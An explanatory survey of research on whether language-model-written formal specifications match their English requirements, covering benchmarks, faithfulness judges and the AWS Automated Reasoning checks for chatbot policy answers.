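*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is tempting to base a specification on the code. One of its problems asks for the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order n. The figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous figure. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the same formula as the postcondition, and the verifier immediately proved that the program satisfied it. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem statement, it defined the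 figure step by step, as the problem does. This definition is closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not prove that it agrees with the formula.

Suppose the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1. The program would return 5 for a single cell. A specification copied from the code would also require 5, and the proof would succeed just as easily.

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues collected 903 incorrect C programs written by human contestants. They gave three models the problem statement and the code, without mentioning that the code was wrong, and asked for a specification. Because the programs are wrong, a good specification makes verification fail. Each model produced a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs.

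The verifier accepted the wrong program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts. According to the study's approximate classification, based on test cases, 111 of the specifications in these attempts followed the code's wrong behavior and the other 74 were merely too weak.

Although the method accepted only 7 percent of wrong programs, 40 percent of the 462 programs that passed were wrong, partly because it verified only 277 of 1,500 attempts on correct programs. The benchmark also has more wrong programs than correct ones, which raises the share. With equal numbers, it would still be about 27 percent.

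One remedy is to hide the code from the model. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) gave models only a function's name, inputs and English description. Ye and colleagues found that showing models a correct program barely improved the specifications they wrote and sometimes made them worse, so hiding the code seems to do little harm.

A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and nobody can write one without seeing the loop. When Wang and colleagues withheld the code, the share of correct programs that passed verification fell from 18.5 to 9.3 percent. A sensible compromise is to write the postcondition from the requirement alone, then show the model the code so that it can add the invariants without changing the postcondition. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this, but the model could still revise the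 postcondition in the second step. The number of correct specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680. Rounds of feedback from the verifier and a second model raised it to 799, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the feedback than without it.

GPT-5.5 also judged a subset of the programs by reasoning step by step in English. It recognized 87.5 percent of the correct programs and wrongly approved about 6 percent of the incorrect ones. The basic formal method verified only 25 percent of the correct programs. The models wrote their specifications with extended reasoning switched off, so the method could probably do better. But with specifications of this quality, adding a verifier made the answers less useful.

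### How often models get the specification right

Estimates of how often language models write correct specifications vary widely. In 2025, the best model in VERINA, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct specification for 52.3 percent of the tasks. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did so for 57.2 percent of the problems in VeriContest, with one attempt per problem, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 27.2 percent. GPT-5.5 solved 97.5 percent of the same problems when it only had to write the program.

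Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a much lower figure for HumanEval. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote an acceptable Rocq specification for 46 of the 164 problems, or 28 percent. But they accepted a specification only if a model could prove that it holds for hundreds of correct outputs, and the proofs often failed. Specifications by human experts passed this stage for only 50 problems. The 28 percent is therefore better read as a minimum for models from late 2025.

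Some of the failures were real, however. In one problem, the program must return the longest string in a list, or the first one if several are equally long. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that compiled, but no program could meet it because, for a list containing "a" twice, it required 1 to be no larger than 0.

Models have improved much faster at writing proofs. Given a correct specification and program, GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof for about 14 percent of VeriContest's problems in one attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

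Claude is newer than GPT-5.5, but it could also run Lean without limit and correct its mistakes. Such feedback makes a large difference. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's score rose from 14.5 percent after one round of repair to 48.5 percent after ten.

Newer models would probably also score above GPT-5.5's 57 percent at writing specifications, but they get much less help with that task. "Result >= 0" is valid Dafny, so the model will get no error message showing that it is a poor definition of a maximum. Serbanuta and colleagues, who verify software professionally, say they do not yet know how much of their success will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

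## Testing whether a specification means what was asked

A verifier's verdict is a poor test of whether a specification is faithful to the requirement. Wang and colleagues asked three models to write specifications for incorrect programs, which should fail verification. GPT-5.5's valid specifications made verification fail most often, but only about a third of them matched the requirement.

An alternative is to ask a language model whether the specification agrees with the requirement. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications it had written for programming-contest problems. Test cases showed that 191 of them were wrong, and the model approved 49 of these (26 percent). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed the tests, so about one in seven of the specifications it approved was wrong.

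Judges also raise false alarms, especially on hard material. *ProofPatch* (2026) reports that a judge of Lean statements was right 84.5 percent of the time overall. But among 143 graduate-level statements, it flagged 78 as unfaithful and was right about only 40 of those. Giving the judge evidence from Lean's kernel, such as proof that a statement is false, didn't help, because the judge had already flagged most of the statements this evidence exposes.

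### A description written without the requirement

A model given the request "sort a list" before it checks a formal specification may interpret the specification as requiring sorting even when it requires less. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives only the formal text and describes in plain English what that text guarantees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the description with the original requirement, without access to the formal text, and reports any difference in what they guarantee.

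One of their examples is a Dafny method, remove_front, that should remove the first item of an array a and return the rest as c. The postcondition should be the second of these lines, but the faulty version has the first:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]     // faulty
ensures a[1..] == c[..]                 // correct
```

Dafny counts positions from 0, and a range leaves out its upper end. The array 4, 8, 15 has length 3, so the faulty line covers positions 0 and 1 and requires the result 4, 8 instead of the correct 8, 15. The faulty line looks plausible to anyone who expects the method to drop one item.

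Without that expectation, Haiku described the result as containing "all elements except the last one". Sonnet compared this description with the requirement and reported that the method removes an element from the wrong end. The description made the error easier to detect because two English sentences are easier to compare than a sentence and an index range.

### Why the benchmark includes harmless edits

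Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and a formal text, to measure how well this works. The 362 pairs in Dafny come from textbook programs. The rest come from mathematics competition problems, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and 656 in Rocq.

Most faulty pairs in such a benchmark are correct pairs that somebody has changed to make them wrong, for example by negating a theorem or altering a number. A judge could score well by noticing that a text looks edited, without understanding it. The team therefore also made 1,029 edits that leave the meaning unchanged, such as replacing a statement P with "not not P" or merging two postconditions into one, and labeled the resulting pairs as faithful. The team used Dafny and Lean to prove that each edited text in those languages was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq,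 it used only edits that preserve the meaning of any statement.

The score is *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts every pair gets 100 and 0, which average to 50.

| Macro recall, with Sonnet as judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
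| Single call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

In the single call, Sonnet receives the requirement and the formal text together. The hints list harmless edits and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's judge receives them too. The fair comparison is therefore with the middle row, where claimcheck's advantage is 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of that advantage comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the share of faithful statements that the judge wrongly rejected fell from about 30 to 13 percent, but the share of unfaithful statements that it wrongly accepted rose from 4.1 to 11.6 percent. Macro recall weights the two error rates equally. Someone relying on a proof in a dangerous setting might well prefer the single call, because it misses fewer unfaithful statements.

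Further experiments changed one part of the procedure at a time. When Haiku could see the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, presumably because the descriptions drifted toward what the requirement asked for. Showing Sonnet the formal text along with the description lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, and then removing the description lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0. Leaving some of the benchmark's harmless edits off the list of hints changed the score by less than a point, so the judge wasn't using the hints as an answer key.

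The gain nearly disappears with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call without hints, which is better than claimcheck with Sonnet on every language except Dafny. When Gemini was given the hints, adding the description changed its score by less than a point. The judge was also given the formal text in that test, so withholding it might still help Gemini a little. For two weaker judges, the description raised scores by 6 to 27 points over a plain single call. On this benchmark, the choice of judge matters more than the procedure.

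The benchmark may be too easy to tell good judges apart. All its texts are short, and 92 percent of the unfaithful Isabelle statements are negations of the correct one. Models' own mistakes are usually subtler. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of model-written Lean statements, in which a judge that saw both texts clearly outperformed one that compared English descriptions.

### Translating into logic twice

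In claimcheck, a language model still gives the verdict. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses an SMT solver instead. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. The solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

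The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, 44.7 percent of the traffic rules passed on the first attempt. For each rule that failed, Claude judged which of the three translations had first lost the meaning, then redid that translation and any later ones. After up to three rounds of repair, 85.3 percent passed.

Claude's formulas for the law did not improve nearly as much. In about three quarters of the diagnoses for traffic rules, Claude attributed the error to the translation back into English or to the second formula. Repairing those does not change the first formula, which is the one people would use.

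A more basic problem is that the second formula depends only on the first. Suppose a rule forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus unless a police officer waves them on, and the first formula omits the exception. The English version of that formula and the second formula will omit it too, and the solver will correctly report that the two formulas are equivalent. If the model never made a mistake after the first formula, every rule would pass, however bad that formula was. Passing is evidence of faithfulness only because a rule that leads the model to make mistakes in the later steps probably led it to make one in the first step too.

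Some evidence supports this connection. A small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. It classified the pair as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the solver's check as for rules that passed, but it also did so for about 16 percent of the rules that passed. The small model is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed contained a minor error, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failures were false alarms. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate.

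Comparing the back-translation with the original rule, as claimcheck does, could catch the missing exception for the school bus. It wouldn't catch an exception in a different section of the law, because Amrollahi and colleagues translate each rule by itself. A person has to decide which sections belong together. Amrollahi and colleagues also advise having an expert in formal methods review even the rules that pass before using them in safety-critical applications.

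### Agreement between two artificial languages

If a model instead translates the original text several times, a mistake in one translation doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The refund-policy system in the next section uses this method. But models tend to repeat their mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small programming task. The program must find the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it and return its position, or return −1 if there isn't one. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight allowed the answer −1 even when there was such a number. Only five were right, so a vote would select the mistake.

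To remedy this, they have the model write the specification in two artificial languages that make it build the formula in different ways. A program creates the languages by taking ten ordinary specifications for the task, cutting their formulas into pieces, and turning each piece into a word. It cuts in different places for the two languages, so no formula can be converted into its counterpart by exchanging words one for one. For "if p then q", one language might have a single word for "if p then", while the other has separate words for p and for "if … then". The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

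Dai and colleagues counted a specification as correct if it allowed every right answer in their tests and ruled out at least one wrong answer from each of a set of buggy programs. On LiveCodeBench, the harder of two problem sets, 57 percent of the specifications their method accepted were correct, averaged over three model settings. Voting reached 43 percent and a round-trip check 28 percent. On HumanEval+, the easier set, the figures were 60, 52 and 49 percent. So the method helps, but about two in five of the specifications it accepts still count as wrong, including some that the solver could not fully test in time.

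It also abstains on most tasks, accepting a specification for only 30 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted one for 73 and 49 percent. The abstentions were mostly justified, because the initial specifications included a correct one for only 39 and 13 percent of tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. The experiment used small, fast models, and stronger ones would presumably abstain less often.

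The artificial languages only partly prevent shared mistakes. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share wrong in exactly the same way fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on HumanEval+ and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. Both languages consist of pieces of the same initial specifications, so a misunderstanding found in most of those specifications is likely to survive.

In one case, the method revealed an ambiguity in the task. The program had to determine whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description didn't cover an empty word. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "no" for an empty word, and in the other all ten required "yes". The person who wants the program has to decide which is right. If the specifications in both languages had required "yes", the system would have accepted that reading without revealing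 the ambiguity.

### Asking the author about particular cases

Someone who writes a requirement may not be able to read a formula, but can usually say whether a particular behavior is acceptable. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to systems whose behavior unfolds over time. One requirement is that when sensors exceed their limits, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup", meaning the aircraft must climb. It doesn't specify how soon or for how long.

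The tool ARTEMIS first has a language model rewrite the requirement in a restricted form of English, in which every phrase has one fixed meaning in logic. The model proposes several versions, such as "immediately pullup", "at next point pullup" and "eventually pullup". ARTEMIS then shows the requirement's author short sequences of events to accept or reject.

Suppose those three versions are the only candidates. In the first sequence, the aircraft does nothing at step 1 and pulls up at step 2. If the author rejects this, only "immediately" remains. If the author accepts it, "immediately" is ruled out, and a sequence with no pullup until step 3 will separate the other two. ARTEMIS looks for sequences that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. In the paper's example, it needs three questions to narrow nine candidates to one. An older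 tool, LTLTalk, compares candidates in pairs and might need eight questions.

On 218 real requirements from fields such as aviation and medical devices, ARTEMIS used at most 11 questions for any one requirement, while LTLTalk used up to 93. The restricted English also improved the translations. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, made ten attempts at each requirement, at least one was acceptable for 1.57 times as many requirements as with the best competing method.

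A program answered these questions using an expert's specification, so the experiment doesn't show how often human authors would misjudge a sequence. The questions can also only select from the candidate specifications. For 14 percent of the requirements, Gemini produced no acceptable candidate in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers added the experts' versions before counting questions. In real use, an author could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong specification. Before the questions start, the author must also confirm that the parts the model split the requirement into cover all of it.

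Monty, the tool in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), filters the candidates first and asks only when a doubt remains. It formalizes single sentences about Java methods, such as one saying that if the index is valid, the list will have the inserted element at that index afterward. A language model writes five formal versions of the sentence, and Monty runs the method on generated inputs to see which versions hold. A model also describes each version in English and scores how well the description's clauses match those of the original sentence. Monty discards any version with an average score below 0.6, which in this example removes one that does not cover insertion at the end of the list.

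Monty then keeps the best version that the code satisfies and the best version that it doesn't. Keeping only the first would mean assuming that the code is correct, so a bug could end up in the specification. If both versions exist, Monty finds a case where they differ and asks the user about it. In this example, the case is inserting null, Java's marker for a missing value, because one version can't handle the comparison with null.

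Of the answers that Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, gave on 416 sentences, 75.0 percent were correct on the first attempt and 91.6 percent with Monty. On a sample of 96 sentences, this share rose from 88.5 to 95.6 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6 to 92.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 improved mainly by declining to answer five times, as its number of correct answers rose only from 85 to 87. Abstaining is useful if someone handles the declined sentences.

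Monty did much worse on 66 sentences that describe something the code does not do. With GPT-oss, a larger open model, only 61 percent of its answers were correct. The models tended to write statements that were true of the code even when the English sentence was not, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding bugs.

Questions to the user played a small part in these results. With each of the two models, Monty generated a question with at least one correct option out of two for only nine of the 416 sentences, and a program again stood in for the user. Monty also generates no question if all the versions share a reading. For example, people sometimes use "positive" to include zero, but if every version excludes zero, the author won't be told that the word could be read either way.

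### When the requirement is at fault

A mismatch between the English and the formal text can also mean that the English is wrong. In 62 of claimcheck's Dafny pairs, the contract is fine but the requirement has been altered. One contract specifies swapping two integers, while the altered requirement is only to assign the second to the first. A judge should report the mismatch, but only someone who knows what the program is for can tell which text to correct.

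If the requirement and the contract have the same gap, there may be no mismatch to report. The collection that the Dafny pairs come from includes 60 programs whose requirement and contract were weakened together. Amster and colleagues left these programs out because the two texts often still agree, even though neither describes the intended program.

The same happens if a customer asks for "a program that returns a list in increasing order" and forgets to say that the list should contain the original items. A specification that accepts an empty list as output is then a faithful translation. It would pass claimcheck, and it could pass a round-trip check or a comparison between two languages. Post2Exe could expose the omission, but only with a correct program to supply the right outputs. Showing the customer an example with an empty list as output would also work if at least one candidate specification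 rejects that output.

Models have learned what sorting normally means, so one may well add the missing condition unasked. Claimcheck could then justifiably report that the specification guarantees more than was required. Strictly speaking, the translation is unfaithful, but the customer would probably want to keep the addition and correct the request.

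## Checking a chatbot's answers against an airline's refund policy

An airline's refund policy is much longer than a request to sort a list, and it is written for passengers and lawyers rather than programmers. If the airline lets a chatbot answer questions about the policy, it needs to know whether each answer agrees with the text. A solver can check this, but only after a language model has translated both the policy and the answer into logic.

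Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold such a check since August 2025 under the name Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model translates the policy into logical rules once, in advance, and experts can then correct them. Each answer must be translated while the customer waits, so no expert can review the translation. Instead, three language models translate the answer and a solver compares their translations.

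### From a policy document to typed variables and rules

The paper's main example is an invented admission policy for a park:

- Regular admission costs $50. In the low season, the fee is 75 percent of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40 percent discount. Whenever a discount applies, the park adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits, which count as $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in units of five. For anyone who uses them, the discount is at most 25 percent.
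- A federal tax of 10 percent applies to the final expense.

ARc splits a document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can formalize and writes variables and rules for them. Every variable has a type. For the park, isLowSeason is true or false, admissionFeeAfterDiscount is a number, and ageClass takes one value from a fixed list that includes SENIOR.

The choice of variable type can also cause errors. The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns against using a single variable, customerType, with the values VETERAN and TEACHER. The variable can hold only one value at a time, so the logic would rule out a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher. Using a separate true-or-false variable for each avoids the problem.

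Each variable also has an English description, which the language models later use to match a customer's words to the right variable. AWS considers these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24.

The rules are in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. Two of the park's rules are

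```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) admissionFeeAfterDiscount)
```

The first line sets the low-season admission fee at 0.75 times the base fee. The second limits credits to half of the fee after discounts. As in Logic-LM, the language model can retry when a rule has invalid syntax.

Because the model works passage by passage, it may give one thing two names or reuse a name for something else. ARc therefore measures how similar the variables are in meaning, merges the ones that are close enough, and renames any that share a name but mean different things. The merged set of variables and rules is called the policy model.

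### Two questions for the solver

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. ARc translates this exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is what the chatbot claimed:

```
Premises:    ageClass = SENIOR
             isLowSeason
             totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
Conclusion:  not isEntryAllowed
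```

Call the policy model M, the premises P and the conclusion C. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". The four main verdicts correspond to the possible answers to two questions about satisfiability:

| Verdict | Formula | Can M, P and C all be true? | Can M, P and ¬C all be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | yes | no |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | no | yes |
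| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | yes | yes |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | no | no |

An answer is Valid if it must be true, Invalid if it must be false, and Satisfiable if it could be either, depending on something the customer and the chatbot left out. The result is Impossible if the premises contradict the policy model, so that no such customer could exist. ARc has to test for this before it reports Valid or Invalid, because a contradiction entails every conclusion.

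For the senior in the park, the verdict is Satisfiable. The reason is that the outcome depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Rest of the fee, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
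| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can use at most 15 credits, since credits come in fives and half of $38.125 is just over $19. With 15 credits, the visitor gets in and has six cents left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models from 2025, wrongly approved the chatbot's answer. Both ruled out credits because they reduce the discount, without calculating the total.

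ARc detected the mistake and returned both scenarios, which a chatbot can use to write a better answer. But most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, rather than possibly right. The customer asked whether *some* way of paying would work, and ARc's rules can't contain "there is some" or "for every". Bayless and colleagues left these out because policies written for ordinary readers seldom need complex versions of them. Without them, the solver can assume that the visitor buys no credits. By the same reasoning, the answer "Yes, $35.40 is enough" would also be Satisfiable. To be Valid, the answer would have to mention the credits.

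The result also depends on how the translator interprets the last line of the policy. Bayless and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends, $32.125. If "the final expense" meant the admission fee of $38.125, the tax would be about $3.81 and the total $35.94. Under that reading, the visitor could not get in either way, and the chatbot would be right. The solver's arithmetic is correct under both readings, so only the park can decide which one to use.

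### Comparing three translations of an answer

A language model might also mistranslate the exchange, for instance by leaving out the low season. ARc therefore uses redundant translation. Three language models each produce a list of premise–conclusion pairs, and ARc gives every pair a confidence score, the share of the three translations that support it. A translation T supports the pair P, C if

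```
T ⊨ (P ⇒ C)    and    T ⊭ ¬P
```

In words, T has to entail "if P, then C" without making P impossible, since support that came from a contradiction would mean nothing.

If two models conclude that the senior can't enter and one concludes the opposite, the pairs score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, ARc requires 3/3, so neither pair gets a verdict. Instead, ARc reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows a case where the translations differ.

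A translation counts as support for a claim if it entails the claim, even if the claim doesn't entail the translation. Suppose two models translate a remark as "if you have exactly $50, you can enter" and a third translates it as "if you have at least $50, you can enter". The narrower claim scores 3/3 because the third translation entails it too. The broader claim scores 1/3 because the other two translations don't entail it. ARc can then check the narrower claim, but it also reports the ambiguity. According to AWS's documentation, an answer's overall result is its worst finding, and an ambiguous translation ranks as the worst.

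The policy model may have no variable for some of what a customer writes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the model has no variable for whether a note is fake, ARc may find this Valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS advises its customers to treat such lists as a warning. A developer has to program the chatbot to act on these warnings, because ARc reports its findings but doesn't block answers.

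Redundant translation applies only to the customer's question and the chatbot's answer. All three language models use the same policy model, so if one of its rules is wrong, their translations can agree and still lead to the wrong verdict.

### An exception in another part of the document

Bayless and colleagues found such mistakes when they tried ARc on Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out a refund for passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which such passengers can get one after all. ARc produced these two rules, among others:

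```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

Each rule is a reasonable translation of its own passage. The team then tested a question from a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated, together with the correct answer, that the passenger is eligible for a refund. Both rules apply to this passenger, but one forbids the refund and the other requires it, so the verdict was Impossible.

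A human reader understands that the later passage limits the earlier one. In logic, the limit has to be part of the first rule:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
```

The other special circumstances need the same treatment. Bayless and colleagues describe such missed exceptions as a recurring pattern. Translating a document in separate passages probably makes them more common, because the exception may not be in the model's input when it writes the general rule.

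Checking that the rules can all be true together doesn't reveal the conflict, because they are all true of a passenger who traveled as planned, for example. The two original rules together imply that if a passenger is denied boarding and stays behind, the flight didn't operate. This is absurd, but it doesn't produce a contradiction until somebody asks about a passenger who was denied boarding and stayed behind when the flight did operate.

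It would have been worse if ARc had missed the later passage entirely. It would have applied only the general rule, and so judged the correct answer Invalid and a refusal of the refund Valid. The three translations of the answer would have shown no sign of the problem.

AWS's current documentation describes a feature that could help here but that the 2025 paper doesn't mention. When ARc creates a policy model, it also produces a *fidelity report*, which breaks the document into numbered statements, links each rule to the statements it came from, and scores the model from 0 to 1 for coverage and for accuracy. A reader could use the report to see whether any rule came from the passage on denied boarding. The report might help less with the conflict that actually occurred, since each of the two rules matches its own source statement. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners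 A Go At AI Agent Governance* that in December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that turns plain-language policies into rules for AI agents and looks for gaps and conflicts among them.

### What experts can do about the rules

To help experts vet a policy model, ARc includes a linter, a program that flags common mistakes such as unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can also inspect the rules one by one, either in SMT-LIB or in structured English. ARc produces the English from an "if … then …" template rather than a language model, which might describe a rule incorrectly. When experts find a mistake, they can explain it in ordinary words and have a language model repair the rule.

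The third way is testing. An expert can write a question and answer together with the verdict they should get. If ARc returns a different verdict, either the rules or the translation of the test could be wrong. ARc can also have the solver generate scenarios directly from the rules. This involves no translation, so if the expert disagrees with what the rules imply for a scenario, the mistake must be in the rules. But the scenarios can only use variables already in the policy model, so an exception without a variable will never appear in one, although an alert expert may notice that it is missing.

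Vetting took several person-hours for the Ryanair policy. Some of that time went into deciding what the policy means. It offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one. It is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Bayless and colleagues accept that only people with the authority to interpret a policy can settle such questions.

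They then compared the original rules with the vetted ones on 62 test cases, 44 of which were correct answers. With the original rules, ARc approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the other 18. With the vetted rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the others. This is encouraging because both numbers improved, whereas requiring more agreement among the translations tends to reduce both right and wrong approvals.

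But the test is small, and 20 approvals without a mistake can't show that mistakes are rare. Only about a third of the cases were held out, so the experts could have used the rest while revising the rules. Even after vetting, ARc failed to approve more than half of the correct answers, although a third of the test cases were sentences copied from the policy.

Vetting is also difficult for long documents. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document, and Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that policy models of this size are hard for people to review.

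### What "99 percent sound" means

At the launch, AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) makes a stronger claim, offering "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's responses follow the company's rules. But according to the documentation, the solver's part is mathematically sound while the translation may contain errors.

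In the paper, 99 percent isn't accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that are right. By that measure, ARc scored 42.7 percent in the main test. The paper's headline figure is for "soundness", which it defines as

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all answers checked)
```

The test used 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. Two thirds of the answers were correct. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. Nobody vetted the rules. The published counts add up to 1,566 verdicts, or three for each pair.

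ARc approved 176 answers, of which 163 were right and 13 wrong. Its soundness is 99.2 percent because the 13 wrong approvals make up 0.8 percent of all 1,566 answers. An operator can use that 0.8 percent to estimate how often a random customer will receive a wrong answer marked Valid. For a customer who has just received an answer marked Valid, the relevant figure is 7.4 percent, the share of approved answers that were wrong.

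Soundness means little without *recall*, the share of correct answers that the system approves. A system that approves nothing has a soundness of 100 percent, and one that approves everything written by a chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time has a soundness of 99 percent. ARc's recall was 15.6 percent. Soundness is also a lenient measure. In the Ryanair test with the original rules, it was 96.8 percent even though 2 of 13 approvals were wrong.

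The 2025 paper confuses matters by introducing soundness as "the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid". That describes precision, which was 92.6 percent. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a revised version with the same title, correct the description and repeat the test on 563 pairs with newer language models as judges. Both versions compare ARc with three calls to a language model that reads the policy and judges the answer directly, without any logic:

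| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 version** | | | | | |
| ARc, all three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 332 | 22 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| Language model, all three judgments agree | 304 | 26 | 7.9% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| **Revised version** | | | | | |
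| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Language model, all three judgments agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |

In the 2025 version, redundant translation halved the number of approvals without making them more reliable, but in the revised version the approvals became somewhat more reliable. The differences depend on only a few mistakes, and since each pair counts three times, the 13 wrong approvals may come from as few as five different answers. The language-model judges approved about twice as many answers as the logic-based system, and their approvals were wrong only slightly more often, so the table doesn't support the idea that a logic-based system's approvals are much more reliable.

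The revised version also includes LINC, an older system that translates problems into logic. LINC has the highest soundness in the table, 99.9 percent, with 75 correct approvals and one incorrect one. It failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases, but this does not lower its soundness score.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They say they chose it because their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They also argue that false approvals do far more harm than refusals. If a chatbot wrongly offers someone a loan at 0 percent interest, the company has a real problem, but it can send an unapproved answer back to the chatbot for revision or pass it to an employee.

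This is a good reason to prefer a cautious system, but 5.6 or 7.4 percent is still not a small error rate for approved answers. ARc also withheld approval from 89 percent of the answers in the 2025 test, and a person or another system has to deal with those.

The reliability of an approval also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The 2025 test had about two correct answers for every incorrect one. Among approved answers, the ratio was about 12.5 to one, so approval multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by roughly six. If the same factor held for a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, a little under 1 percent of approved answers would be wrong, compared with 5 percent of all its answers. The factor might not hold, because a chatbot's natural mistakes may be harder for ARc to detect than the altered answers in the test. An and colleagues mention this limitation.

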